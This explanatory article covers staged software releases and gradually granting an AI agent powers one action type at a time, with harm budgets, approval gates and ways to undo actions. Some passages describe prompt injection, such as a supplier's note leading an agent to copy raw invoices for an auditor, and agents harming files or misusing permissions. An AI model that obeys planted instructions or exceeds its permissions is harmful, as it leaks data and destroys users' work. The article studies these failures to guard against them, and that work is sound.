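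The same stage is very unlikely to catch rarer harm. Suppose one request in a million leads the system to leak a customer's medical file. At full exposure this happens every ten days on average, but a five-day stage has about a 0.3% chance of catching it. To be reasonably sure the leak rate is lower than this, the team would need three million clean requests, which takes over eight years at 1% exposure and a month at full exposure. If each leak costs $1 million, leaks at full exposure cost an average of $100,000 a day, and a clean first stage is almost no evidence against this. A team that can guess what the rare harm looks like should test thousands of such situations before release.

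The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that someone would recognise an error. A thousand requests from 20 similar customers provide much less evidence than a thousand from a varied group. Trials with no recorded errors are not evidence against a fault that nobody measures, which is why OpenAI's small test of the GPT-4o update missed the model's flattery.

### Letting results set the size of each stage

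Many companies fix the size of their stages in advance. Apple's App Store, for example, offers developers a phased release that always follows the same seven-day schedule. On a fixed schedule, a version that is clearly fine reaches users no faster than one that still looks doubtful.

Another way to compare the two launches is to fix a limit on harm and measure how long each takes to reach it. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* sets a similar limit for reliability as a whole. A service that promises to handle 99.9% of requests correctly and receives a million of them in four weeks may fail on 1,000. The policy attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, so a release can easily use up this allowance. A version that fails on 20% of requests would use it up in about three and a half hours if it handled all requests, but in two weeks if it handled 1% of them.

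Li, Mao and Bojinov designed an algorithm that sets the size of each stage based on a limit on losses. Before the release, the team chooses the largest total loss it will accept, *B*, and the probability *δ* of exceeding *B* that it will tolerate. The loss is the difference in some measure, such as sales or visits, between what users given the new version did and what they would have done with the old one. Since nobody can observe the same user with both versions, the algorithm estimates this difference using data from users who kept the old version.

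The tolerance *δ* covers the entire release, so the algorithm divides it among the stages. If stage *t* gets a tolerance of *Δₜ*, the shares have to satisfy

(1 − *Δ*₁)(1 − *Δ*₂)…(1 − *Δ*ₜ) ≥ 1 − *δ*

up to the last stage. With a total tolerance of 5% and ten equal stages, each gets about 0.51%. Before each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of the average loss per user, and how uncertain that estimate is, from all the results so far. It then picks the largest number of users for whom the probability of exceeding the budget stays within that stage's tolerance. With normally distributed outcomes, this number is the solution of a quadratic equation, so a team can compute it from averages and variances without running simulations.

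In a simplified example with invented figures, which ignores chance differences between individual users, a team has a budget of $1,000 for losses. It expects no loss on average, but its estimate of the average loss per user has a standard deviation of $1. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, there is about a 0.51% chance that the average loss exceeds $2.57 per user. The first stage can therefore include 1,000/2.57, or about 389 users, with about a 0.51% chance of exceeding the budget. If that stage shows no average loss and reduces the standard deviation to $0.10, the second stage can include about 3,890 users at the same risk. If it shows an average loss of $0.20 with the same reduction in standard deviation, it has used about $78 of the budget, and the second stage can include about 2,000 users.

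So the algorithm can widen a release even when the new version looks slightly harmful, if the budget allows. It is designed to get the new version to half of all users as fast as the budget permits, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. Someone still has to decide whether the version is worth keeping.

*Balance Risk and Reward*, the conference version of Li, Mao and Bojinov's paper, simulated 5,000 releases for each of five kinds of outcome. Each release had ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 units of loss and a 5% tolerance for exceeding it. In four of the five cases, the average effect of the new version stayed the same throughout, and losses exceeded the budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs. This held for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with unusually many extreme values, although the formulas assume a normal distribution. The paper describes two of these four cases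 as improvements, probably because of a sign error, since a better version would hardly ever exhaust the budget.

The algorithm was therefore safer than necessary, and could perhaps have widened some releases faster. In the fifth case, the new version started out as good as the old one but got worse by one unit per user in every stage. The losses exceeded the budget in 18.28% of runs, more than three times the tolerance. Li and colleagues expected this, since the algorithm predicts each stage from the ones before it. An AI assistant could follow a similar pattern if people trusted it with more serious questions as they got used to it. A long detection lag causes the same problem, because the algorithm treats each user's outcome as known by the end of the stage.

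Teams often repair a new version between stages, so the researchers also simulated a version that began two units per user worse than the old one and improved by half a unit per stage. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the release sometimes never reached half of users. Saving some of the budget or the tolerance for later stages made the release faster overall, because more was left once the version had become good. A team that expects to make repairs between stages, rather than roll back, should probably keep its early stages smaller than the full budget would allow.

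The evidence that the algorithm beats other methods is weaker. Li and colleagues compared it with a method from clinical trials that gives the new version to more users as that version becomes more likely to be the better one. This method did not keep to the budget, and it started too aggressively or too cautiously depending on a setting that the team running the release has to choose. Because the method doesn't take a budget into account, the comparison is a fairly weak test.

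They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where one of them worked. Individual records were private, so they simulated users from each stage's averages. With a suitable budget, the algorithm produced roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement. However, in the preprint's figures the new version was never worse than the old one at any stage, so the comparison can't show how well either schedule would have worked for a harmful release.

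Nobody has yet shown that the algorithm does better than a fixed schedule with a sensible stopping rule. A rough calculation with the simulated numbers suggests that such a schedule would be hard to beat on safety. Suppose the new version does one unit of harm per user, and a team exposes 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the 500 users in the first five stages, then 50% in each later one. Without a stopping rule, the total harm passes 500 units in the seventh stage. But after five stages it is only about 190, and the measured harm is about four times its standard error, so a team that checked its results would very likely have stopped. The algorithm is more likely to help by releasing good versions faster and by making the team state how much harm it will accept.

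### Two releases that went wrong

Neither of the two best-documented software failures of this kind involved a language model, but each shows a part of the formula in practice.

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers. Between software releases, the company sends out small files that update the kinds of attack the software looks for. It released one of these files on 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, as part of regular operations, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows computers went into reboot loops.

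CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to files that had 21 fields, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare them with. In all the company's tests, and in the first files it sent out, the 21st field accepted any value, so the software never had to read a 21st value. The file of 19 July required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read one that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

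Several of these files had already gone out without trouble, but none had used the field that failed. The rule of three applies only when the earlier trials resemble the next one, so those releases were not good evidence that the next file was safe, though they may have looked like it.

The fault was easy to recognise because the computers crashed, but reversing it took days. CrowdStrike could replace the file on its own servers, but a computer stuck in a reboot loop might not stay online long enough to download the corrected version. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

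If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed, and had waited for the result, about 80,000 would have gone down instead of more than 8 million. A few hours would probably have been long enough. These files exist to respond quickly to new attacks, so every hour of staging leaves customers without the new protection. But a delay of a few hours was a small drawback compared with ten days of repairs.

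CrowdStrike has since concluded that every such file needs a staged release. New files go first to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups. The company waits between groups and collects data on how the computers are running. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

The company had tested its software extensively, including through Microsoft's certification programme, but it classed the files as configuration data, not code. AI developers could make the same mistake with a system prompt or an agent's list of permissions. Changing either can alter the behaviour of every copy of the system at once, even though the model stays the same.

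Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, staged its release in 2012. To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, it installed the necessary code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what followed.

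The new code reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched on a trading function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept buying and selling regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

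In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Although the installation was staged, every server went live on the same morning, when the exchange's programme started. Between 27 July and 1 August, before the programme began, there were no orders of the kind that would have revealed the missing code. A team also makes a big-bang launch if it installs a new AI model on one server after another, then switches on the model's new function for all users with a single flag.

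The proportion exposed was also a poor measure of the risk. Only one server in eight was faulty, and 212 orders went wrong at first, but there was no limit on what one order could do. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that would stop trading. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. A harm budget would have helped only if exceeding it had stopped the orders automatically.

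Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Senior employees noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened, so the detection lag after the losses began was short. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause while the system continued to trade.

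During that search, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made the losses worse, because the orders still carried the flag and, without the new code, those servers also started running Power Peg. The old version was safe only while nobody sent it orders with that flag, so to go back properly, Knight would have had to stop those orders too.

According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. The SEC also found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would have stopped new trades before anyone knew which code was at fault, though it would not have repaired anything or recovered the money already lost.

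## How can an agent's powers be released one type of action at a time?

Releasing an AI agent to 1% of users limits how many people it can harm, but not how badly it can harm each of them. To limit the severity, a team has to restrict what the agent may do. One way is to release the agent's powers one action type at a time. An action type, such as issuing refunds, is a class of actions that can cause similar harm and be undone in similar ways.

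Take a customer-support agent with five action types. The figures are invented.

| Action type | Actions a day | Loss per error | How staff can undo an error | When they notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag a ticket | 1,000 | $1 | Change the tag at any time | The same day |
| Draft a reply for a colleague | 200 | $2 | Rewrite the draft before sending it | Within minutes |
| Send a reply | 300 | $20 | Send a correction | After about a week |
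| Issue a refund | 40 | $60 | Cancel it within two days | After about a month |
| Delete an account | 10 | $2,000 | They can't | When the customer next tries to log in |

If the company made a single release decision for both tagging tickets and deleting accounts, it would have to either have someone approve 1,000 tags a day along with every deletion or let the agent do both freely. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, lists applying the same oversight to every action regardless of risk as a mistake, because it either slows down routine work or lets dangerous actions through.

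The undo window is the period in which someone can still reverse an action easily. Refunds here have a two-day window, but staff take about a month to notice a wrong refund, so the window hardly helps. For the window to be useful, the company would have to check its refunds sooner or pay them out later.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on how the tool works and what a rollback costs in practice, not on who authorises the action. A manager's approval, for example, does not make a deleted account easier to recover.

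### The ladder for one action type

Each action type can climb a ladder of five steps. For refunds, they are:

1. Report only: the agent records which refund it would have given, and staff decide without seeing its answer.
2. Draft for a person: the agent fills in the refund form, and a person corrects and submits it.
3. Act after approval: the agent submits the refund itself once a person agrees. This is an approval gate.
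4. Act with an undo window: the agent issues the refund without asking, and staff can cancel it for a set period.
5. Act alone: the refund takes effect at once, and staff check samples or totals afterwards.

The biggest change comes at the fourth step, when an action can first take effect without anyone having looked at it. Not every action type has to reach the final step. The company might let the agent tag tickets on its own from the first week but never let it delete an account without approval.

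*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a variation on the fourth step of its autonomy scale, in which an action goes ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes. This delay is useful for emails, but only if someone looks at the email during the wait, because silence counts as consent.

GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, publishes a similar ladder for agents that maintain software projects. According to *Safe Rollout*, teams usually start with reports, move to a "staged" mode that previews the agent's proposed changes, and end with direct changes to the live project. If a preview isn't enough, they can add a shadow evaluation, in which the agent makes real changes to a disposable copy.

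GitHub recommends the preview when the main risk is poor judgement, and the copy when making the change could itself go wrong. For the support agent, a preview would show whether it chooses the right refund, but only a trial with a dummy payment system would show whether it pays the refund twice when the connection drops.

GitHub's software also separates action types. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent can run without permission to change anything itself. It submits requests, and a separate program carries out those that the team has allowed. The team enables each operation separately, and most have their own default limit, such as one new comment or ten closed code proposals. If an operation fails, others that depend on it do not run, but the software does not undo operations that have already succeeded.

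The team also needs a way to restore the agent's earlier settings. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises teams to keep numbered versions of prompts, tool permissions and decision boundaries, and to mark one version as the known-good baseline. The baseline need not be the previous version, which might be an hour old and unproven. AWS wants teams to be able to roll back to the baseline automatically in less than five minutes, and to rehearse the rollback every quarter.

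It also recommends starting each new version on 5–10% of traffic. A team can combine this with release by action type, for example by letting the agent issue refunds to 5% of customers while it tags every ticket.

### When an action may run alone

Whether an action type needs approval depends on what the approval costs and what it prevents. If a reviewer would catch every error, an action may run alone when

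*error rate × expected loss per error < cost of review*

Suppose a review costs $0.50. *Graduated autonomy for AI agents*, a blog post by the training company Data Science Dojo, gives an unsourced range that works out at $0.20 to $0.80 per action. If a wrong permanent deletion costs $2,000, the agent may delete accounts without review only if it gets fewer than one in 4,000 (0.025%) wrong. By the rule of three, the company needs about 12,000 deletions without an error to show this with 95% confidence.

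Now suppose the company keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, which lets it reverse 95% of errors at a cost of $10 each. The other 5% still cost $2,000 each. The expected loss per error falls to 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $2,000, or $109.50. The error rate now only has to be below about 0.46%, which takes about 660 deletions without an error to show.

At ten deletions a day, 12,000 would take more than three years, while 660 would take 66 days. The company must then wait another 30 days, because a deletion doesn't count as clean until its undo window has passed. Without the undo window, the agent would probably have a new model long before it completed the 12,000 deletions. If one deletion turns out to be wrong, the company needs about 1,040 in total instead of 660.

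The table applies the rule to the agent's other actions, except drafting, because a colleague reads every draft anyway. The last column assumes the company knows the agent's true error rates, which in practice it would have to estimate.

| Action type | Error rate must be below | Clean actions needed | Days to collect them | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 50% | 6 | Less than 1 | 4% |
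| Send | 2.5% | 120 | Less than 1 | 1% |
| Refund | 0.83% | 360 | 9 | 2% |
| Delete permanently | 0.025% | 12,000 | 1,200 | 0.4% |
| Delete with a 30-day undo window | 0.46% | 660 | 66 | 0.4% |

Tagging is the safest action to release even though it has the highest error rate, while permanent deletion is the furthest from qualifying despite having the lowest. Judging the agent by its overall accuracy would mostly mean judging its tagging, which makes up nearly two-thirds of its work.

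The expected loss should include harm to outsiders, such as a customer whose records are lost. It is also an average that includes rare, severe errors, and as with the leaked medical file, a short period without errors is almost no evidence against the risk of a severe one. If some emails carry such a risk, the company can split the action type in two, letting the agent send template replies on its own and requiring approval for free-form ones.

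### A big-bang launch and a release by type

Suppose the company gives the agent all its powers at once. Its errors cost an average of $228 a day: $40 for tags, $60 for emails, $48 for refunds and $80 for permanent deletions. Having a person approve all 1,350 of these actions would cost $675 a day, so the full release looks much cheaper if those are the only two choices.

If the company releases the agent by type of action, it lets the agent tag and send on its own, at a loss of $100 a day, and has a person approve refunds and deletions for $25 a day. The total is $125 a day, just over half the cost of the big-bang launch. Drafts cost the same in all three cases.

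The difference is larger when something breaks. Suppose a model update raises the error rate for emails from 1% to 8%, which raises the cost of wrong emails from $60 to $480 a day. If the company released every type of action at once, with a single switch, it can either leave the agent running, at $648 a day, or require approval for everything again, at $675. A manager who looks only at cost would not roll back, and the bad emails would continue.

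If emails have their own switch, the company can require approval for them again, at a cost of $150 a day, while the agent goes on tagging tickets. A rollback that leaves the rest of the agent working is cheaper, so staff are more likely to use it, and to use it early, when they only suspect a problem.

### What moves an action type up or down

An agent should gain autonomy over a type of action only when its record meets the rule for promotion and a person agrees, but it should lose that autonomy without needing anyone's approval. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a framework of this kind, in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. A skill moves up only if people corrected few enough of its latest outputs, and a smaller share than three batches earlier. It must also pass an automatic quality check, if a reliable one exists, and a person must authorise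 the change. The system demotes the skill automatically when corrections become too frequent or the requests too unfamiliar.

The formula, taken literally, would never promote a skill that needed no corrections from the start, because zero is not less than zero. An upper limit based on the review-cost rule avoids this problem. Weber and Taneja tested methods for improving an AI's writing, but not their promotion rule.

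AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* also makes autonomy slower to gain than to lose, but it gives the whole agent one score, based on its last 50 actions. The agent moves up a tier if its score stays high for all 50 actions, and the top tier gives it full access. It moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a minimum. The agent needs five more points to enter a tier than to stay in it, which keeps it from switching back and forth between tiers.

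Fifty actions are too few for some of these powers. Even with no errors in 50 actions, the error rate could still be 6%, which for permanent deletions would mean an expected loss of $120 per deletion. The score also covers the whole agent, so the agent could gain the power to delete accounts largely by tagging tickets well. Counting each type of action separately prevents this, but rare actions then take longer to release.

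An agent should also lose some of its freedom to take a type of action when its model or prompt changes, because the track record comes from the earlier version. AWS puts model changes in the same high-risk tier as increases in autonomy. After a model update, the support agent could keep tagging tickets, because a few dozen would show whether tagging still works. Deletions should require approval again until the new version has its own record of 660 deletions.

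### How much autonomy people already give agents

The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the service through which other businesses use its Claude models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

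If the 0.8% figure is about right, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would have to review about eight actions in a thousand, which supports releasing powers by type of action. Many jobs could still include an irreversible action, though. If such actions were spread evenly, a job with 250 tool calls would include two on average.

Claude assigned these labels, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. When they checked Claude's labels on other data, it had sometimes labelled a person as involved when no one was, so Anthropic calls the 73% an upper bound. Claude also labelled each call separately and could not identify which calls together made up a harmful sequence, or whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample covers one provider, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where people can usually test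 and restore things more easily than in a bank or a hospital.

Anthropic also studied its programming agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users could instead turn on full automatic approval, which released every type of action at once within a session. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

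Anthropic sees the rise as a gradual build-up of trust. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they were still watching. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. Stepping in later works only for actions that someone can still stop or undo, so it would not have helped with the support agent's permanent deletions.

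### Approvals that nobody reads

The support-agent comparison assumed that reviewers catch every error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that they miss most of them. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

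An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. It did not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the test. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 users said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request lacked the information they needed to judge it.

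The review-cost rule therefore has to take missed errors into account. Review is worth its cost only when

*error rate × expected loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of review*

If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, reviewing permanent deletions pays only when the error rate is above about 0.18%, instead of 0.025%. Releasing by action type then costs about $236 a day, slightly more than the big-bang launch, because the company pays for the reviews and most errors still get through. If the company gives deletions a 30-day undo window and drops both reviews, the cost falls to about $152 a day. An undo window doesn't depend on a reviewer paying attention at the moment of approval, but someone still has to notice the error before the window closes.

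An approval gate with a poor review process gives less protection than it seems to, but that doesn't make the action safe for the agent to run alone. The team should improve the gate, limit the damage in some other way, or have people do the work.

Approval requests that give more context can help people reject unsafe actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took about 16 seconds per request. With a display that showed the user's original instructions and the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24% and took about 33 seconds. They also approved fewer of the legitimate requests with this display, 86% instead of 92%.

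If the better display's 33 seconds of review cost $0.50, the plain prompt costs about $0.25. The better display catches 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests, so the extra $0.25 is worth paying when the expected loss from an action is above about $0.83. For the support agent, that includes permanent deletions, at $8 each, and refunds, at $1.20, but not emails, at $0.20. This calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing good requests.

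Much of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts led to 32.5% unsafe approvals, and the difference between the log and the new display could be due to chance. Also, half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which probably kept people alert. Anthropic's test had one dangerous request per session, and in ordinary work months may pass between them, so the 13.6% is probably the better guide.

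Asking for approval less often may help too. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* says that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping, and recommends pausing only where human judgement changes the outcome. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They are evidently reading the plans, though this doesn't prove that they catch the bad ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent work on his own code without approvals but checks each review it writes of a colleague's code.

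A team can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally planting test cases, as Weber and Taneja recommend. If a reviewer stops 12 of 30 deliberately wrong refunds, the catch rate is about 40%, give or take 18 percentage points. The software must not pay the planted refunds that the reviewer approves.

Without such a check, a team can easily mistake a tired reviewer's approvals for evidence that the agent is reliable. Data Science Dojo suggests that a consistently high approval rate is evidence for giving an action more autonomy, but the rate would also be high if the reviewer had stopped reading.

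### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Releasing powers by type of action relies on the harm of each action being visible in that action. Hossain and colleagues give an example where it isn't. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the agent is about to break the user's instruction.

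The support agent could do something similar by changing a customer's email address, which is reversible, and then sending a password-reset link, which is routine. If it does this for an impostor, the impostor gets the account, and the company can't make that person forget what was in it. The company could delay password resets for 24 hours after any change of email address and notify the old address in the meantime.

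Hossain and colleagues' more general solution is a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others and compares the combined effect with the user's instructions. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, one agent caused an unsafe effect in 5% of cases, down from 43%. Their display for reviewers did less well when the violation depended on a link across several steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the display and seven of 30 with the plain log.

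Repeated small actions are easier to control. Even with a $60 limit on each refund, an agent stuck in a loop could pay one every second and lose the company $216,000 in an hour. The company also needs a limit on the daily total, and this limit, unlike Knight Capital's, must stop the payments automatically.

### Putting an action in the wrong class

Some actions have effects that their names don't suggest. Suppose the company has an old program that runs every night and deletes any account whose ticket is tagged "closed at customer's request". The agent, which has been tagging tickets on its own since the first week, can then delete accounts by tagging them. Running code is even harder to classify. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script gives permission for whatever the script contains. When a team can't predict an action's effects,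 it should treat the action as if it will have the most harmful effects possible.

A team can also classify an action correctly but misjudge its cost. If the company thinks a wrong deletion costs $200 when it costs $2,000, it will accept an error rate of up to 0.25% and ask for only 1,200 clean deletions. At that error rate, it would lose an average of $5 per deletion to save a $0.50 review.

Sampling finds some of these mistakes. If staff read 20 of the agent's 300 emails a day, chosen at random, they will find about one error every five days at the usual error rate of 1%. If the rate rises to 8%, they will find about five in three days. This costs $10 a day, compared with $150 for reading every email. But sampling only finds errors after they have happened, so it suits emails and tags much better than permanent deletions.

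Samples and a clean record can't predict what the agent will do when someone attacks it. The 660 clean deletions came from ordinary requests, and a customer who hides instructions in an email may get the agent to make an error it wouldn't otherwise make. Limits therefore have to work even when the agent is misled. Data Science Dojo recommends putting spending limits in the code that carries out the payment, since the model may ignore a limit in the prompt. AWS likewise checks permissions outside the agent, so the agent can ask to delete an account but can't delete it unless deletions are switched on.

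## Can what an agent has done be undone?

Some of an agent's errors will get past every limit and approval gate. Whether anyone can reverse them depends mostly on what the company prepared beforehand and on who has already seen the result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, whoever undoes the action can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to a private file can meet all three, but an email that has reached a customer can't meet the third.

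Software can also return an agent's memory of a task to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that this is always possible, whereas only some of the agent's effects on the world are reversible. For example, rewinding the conversation does not bring back a file the agent deleted. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and working environment together, but keeps notes on the failed attempt for the agent to use.

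*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early design for undoing agents' actions. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than a proposed command. Checking afterwards is safe only if people can undo a bad result or if the possible damage is limited. The paper calls limiting the damage "damage confinement"; for example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX's own confinement is crude, because it just looks for the name of a service in the user's request and gives the agent credentials for that service only. A request to post on Slack therefore does not give the agent access to the user's bank account. The paper reports no measured results.

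### Five ways to go back

The mechanisms below run roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

A **snapshot** is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it brings back everything in the copy, including things nobody knew the agent had damaged, but it removes whatever people have done since. If an agent corrupts a database at 11:00 and staff restore the 10:00 copy at 15:00, they lose five hours of orders along with the error. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone had edited after the agent, restoring the old file erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved the work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped, in which case the software left the file for someone to sort out. Snapshots also take up storage, and restoring a two-terabyte database at 100 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours.

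A **transaction** is a group of changes that a database makes permanent together or not at all. Until the changes are permanent, the database can discard them. GoEX can hold an agent's transaction open until the user approves it, which guarantees that the changes can be discarded but may keep other users waiting. GoEX can instead make the change immediately and have a language model write a command to reverse it. This avoids the wait, but the command may be wrong, so GoEX first tests it on a small mock database.

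*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends transactions to an agent's whole task. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, the software checks the combined result and either releases or discards all of it. The check is meant to catch, for example, an agent that summarises a log containing a secret key and then posts the summary in a chat channel.

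Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in a test before they took effect, compared with 14 for stand-ins the researchers modelled on existing defences. That result is still compatible with missing up to about 6% of similar tasks. Cordon can discard local changes within milliseconds, but it can't recall a message it has released. It is also a poor fit for tasks that need an outside reply partway through, such as getting a supplier's price before placing an order.

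**Soft deletion** hides a record and erases it only later. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, a blog post by miclchen, notes that Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in a system of agents that repair cloud services. When an agent tries to delete a file, the software moves it to a backup volume instead. Restoring a record doesn't undo what happened while it was gone, such as people missing a meeting that had disappeared from their calendars. The company also has to pay for the storage, and it keeps data longer, including data that a customer may have asked it to erase. Soft deletion protects records only if the agent can't permanently erase them itself.

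A **delayed send** holds a message back, which helps only if someone checks it in time. Gmail's 30-second delay is enough for people who notice their own mistakes, but not for staff who have to check an agent's 300 emails a day. miclchen suggests a queue that a person approves in batches, and estimates that 20 routine actions take two to five minutes to review. At that rate, 300 emails would take 30 to 75 minutes a day. If the agent treats a queued email as sent, it may also phone the customer about a message they haven't received.

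Each action needs its own **compensating action**, such as a refund for a charge, and a record of what was done. In an example from Patil and colleagues, software that undoes sent chat messages has to know both that deleting reverses sending and how many messages to delete. Developers can list such pairs of actions in advance, or their system, GoEX, can ask a language model to suggest them and record whether they work. The record is meant to keep the model from being wrong more than once, but even one error may be unacceptable if the action is a large payment.

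### A booking that fails at the third step

Software engineers often handle tasks with several steps using the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to groups of AI agents.

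Suppose a travel company's agent books a hotel room, charges the customer and sends a confirmation. The company does not keep bookings it cannot confirm to the customer.

| What the agent does | What the log records | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a room for $400 | Booking number | Cancel the room (runs second) | $40 cancellation fee |
| Charges the customer $450 | Payment number | Refund the payment (runs first) | $10 card fee and two entries on the customer's statement |
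| Tries to send the confirmation and gets an error | Error message | None | Nothing, if the message never left |

When the confirmation fails, the software should first try again, then try another route, such as a text message. If neither works, it refunds the $450 and cancels the room, which costs the company $50.

The order of the refund and the cancellation matters because the recovery can fail too. If the software refunds the customer first and then can't cancel the room, the company has to pay for an empty room. In the reverse order, a failed refund would leave the customer charged for a booking they no longer have.

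A step can take effect even if it returns an error. Chang and Geng's rule compensates only for the steps before the one that failed. If the mail server sent the confirmation but its reply got lost, following the rule would cancel the room and leave the customer with written confirmation of it. The software therefore has to check whether the message was sent and, if so, send a correction. It also has to check whether a refund has already gone through before trying again, or it will pay the customer twice.

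The company can avoid some of these costs by choosing steps that are easier to undo. If it only reserves the $450 on the customer's card and collects the money after sending the confirmation, there is no charge to refund.

The record of what has happened should be kept outside the language model. Chang and Geng gave four models planning problems in which circumstances changed partway through. In one, a driver had reached the airport at 12:40, and an accident slowed traffic at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had him leaving for the airport just after 1:00. A model that makes this kind of mistake might also try to cancel a booking it never made, or forget one it did make. Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, keeps a separate log to prevent this. The evidence that SagaLLM works is thin, because the paper discusses individual cases without a success rate, and the cases involve timetables, not real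 bookings.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, tested recovery more directly. Their software, RAC, logs every tool call and works backwards through the log if retries and alternatives fail. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs.

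Three runs are too few to rank these methods, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could test it. Still, the results give no reason to expect a stronger model alone to solve the problem. RAC's log does not depend on a model, but in these tests a language model normally had to work out which tool would cancel which booking.

RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool, which would be wrong for most email tools. STRATUS is safer because it does not let an agent take an action that has no undo. A company that needs such actions can require approval for them.

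### When others have already used the wrong data

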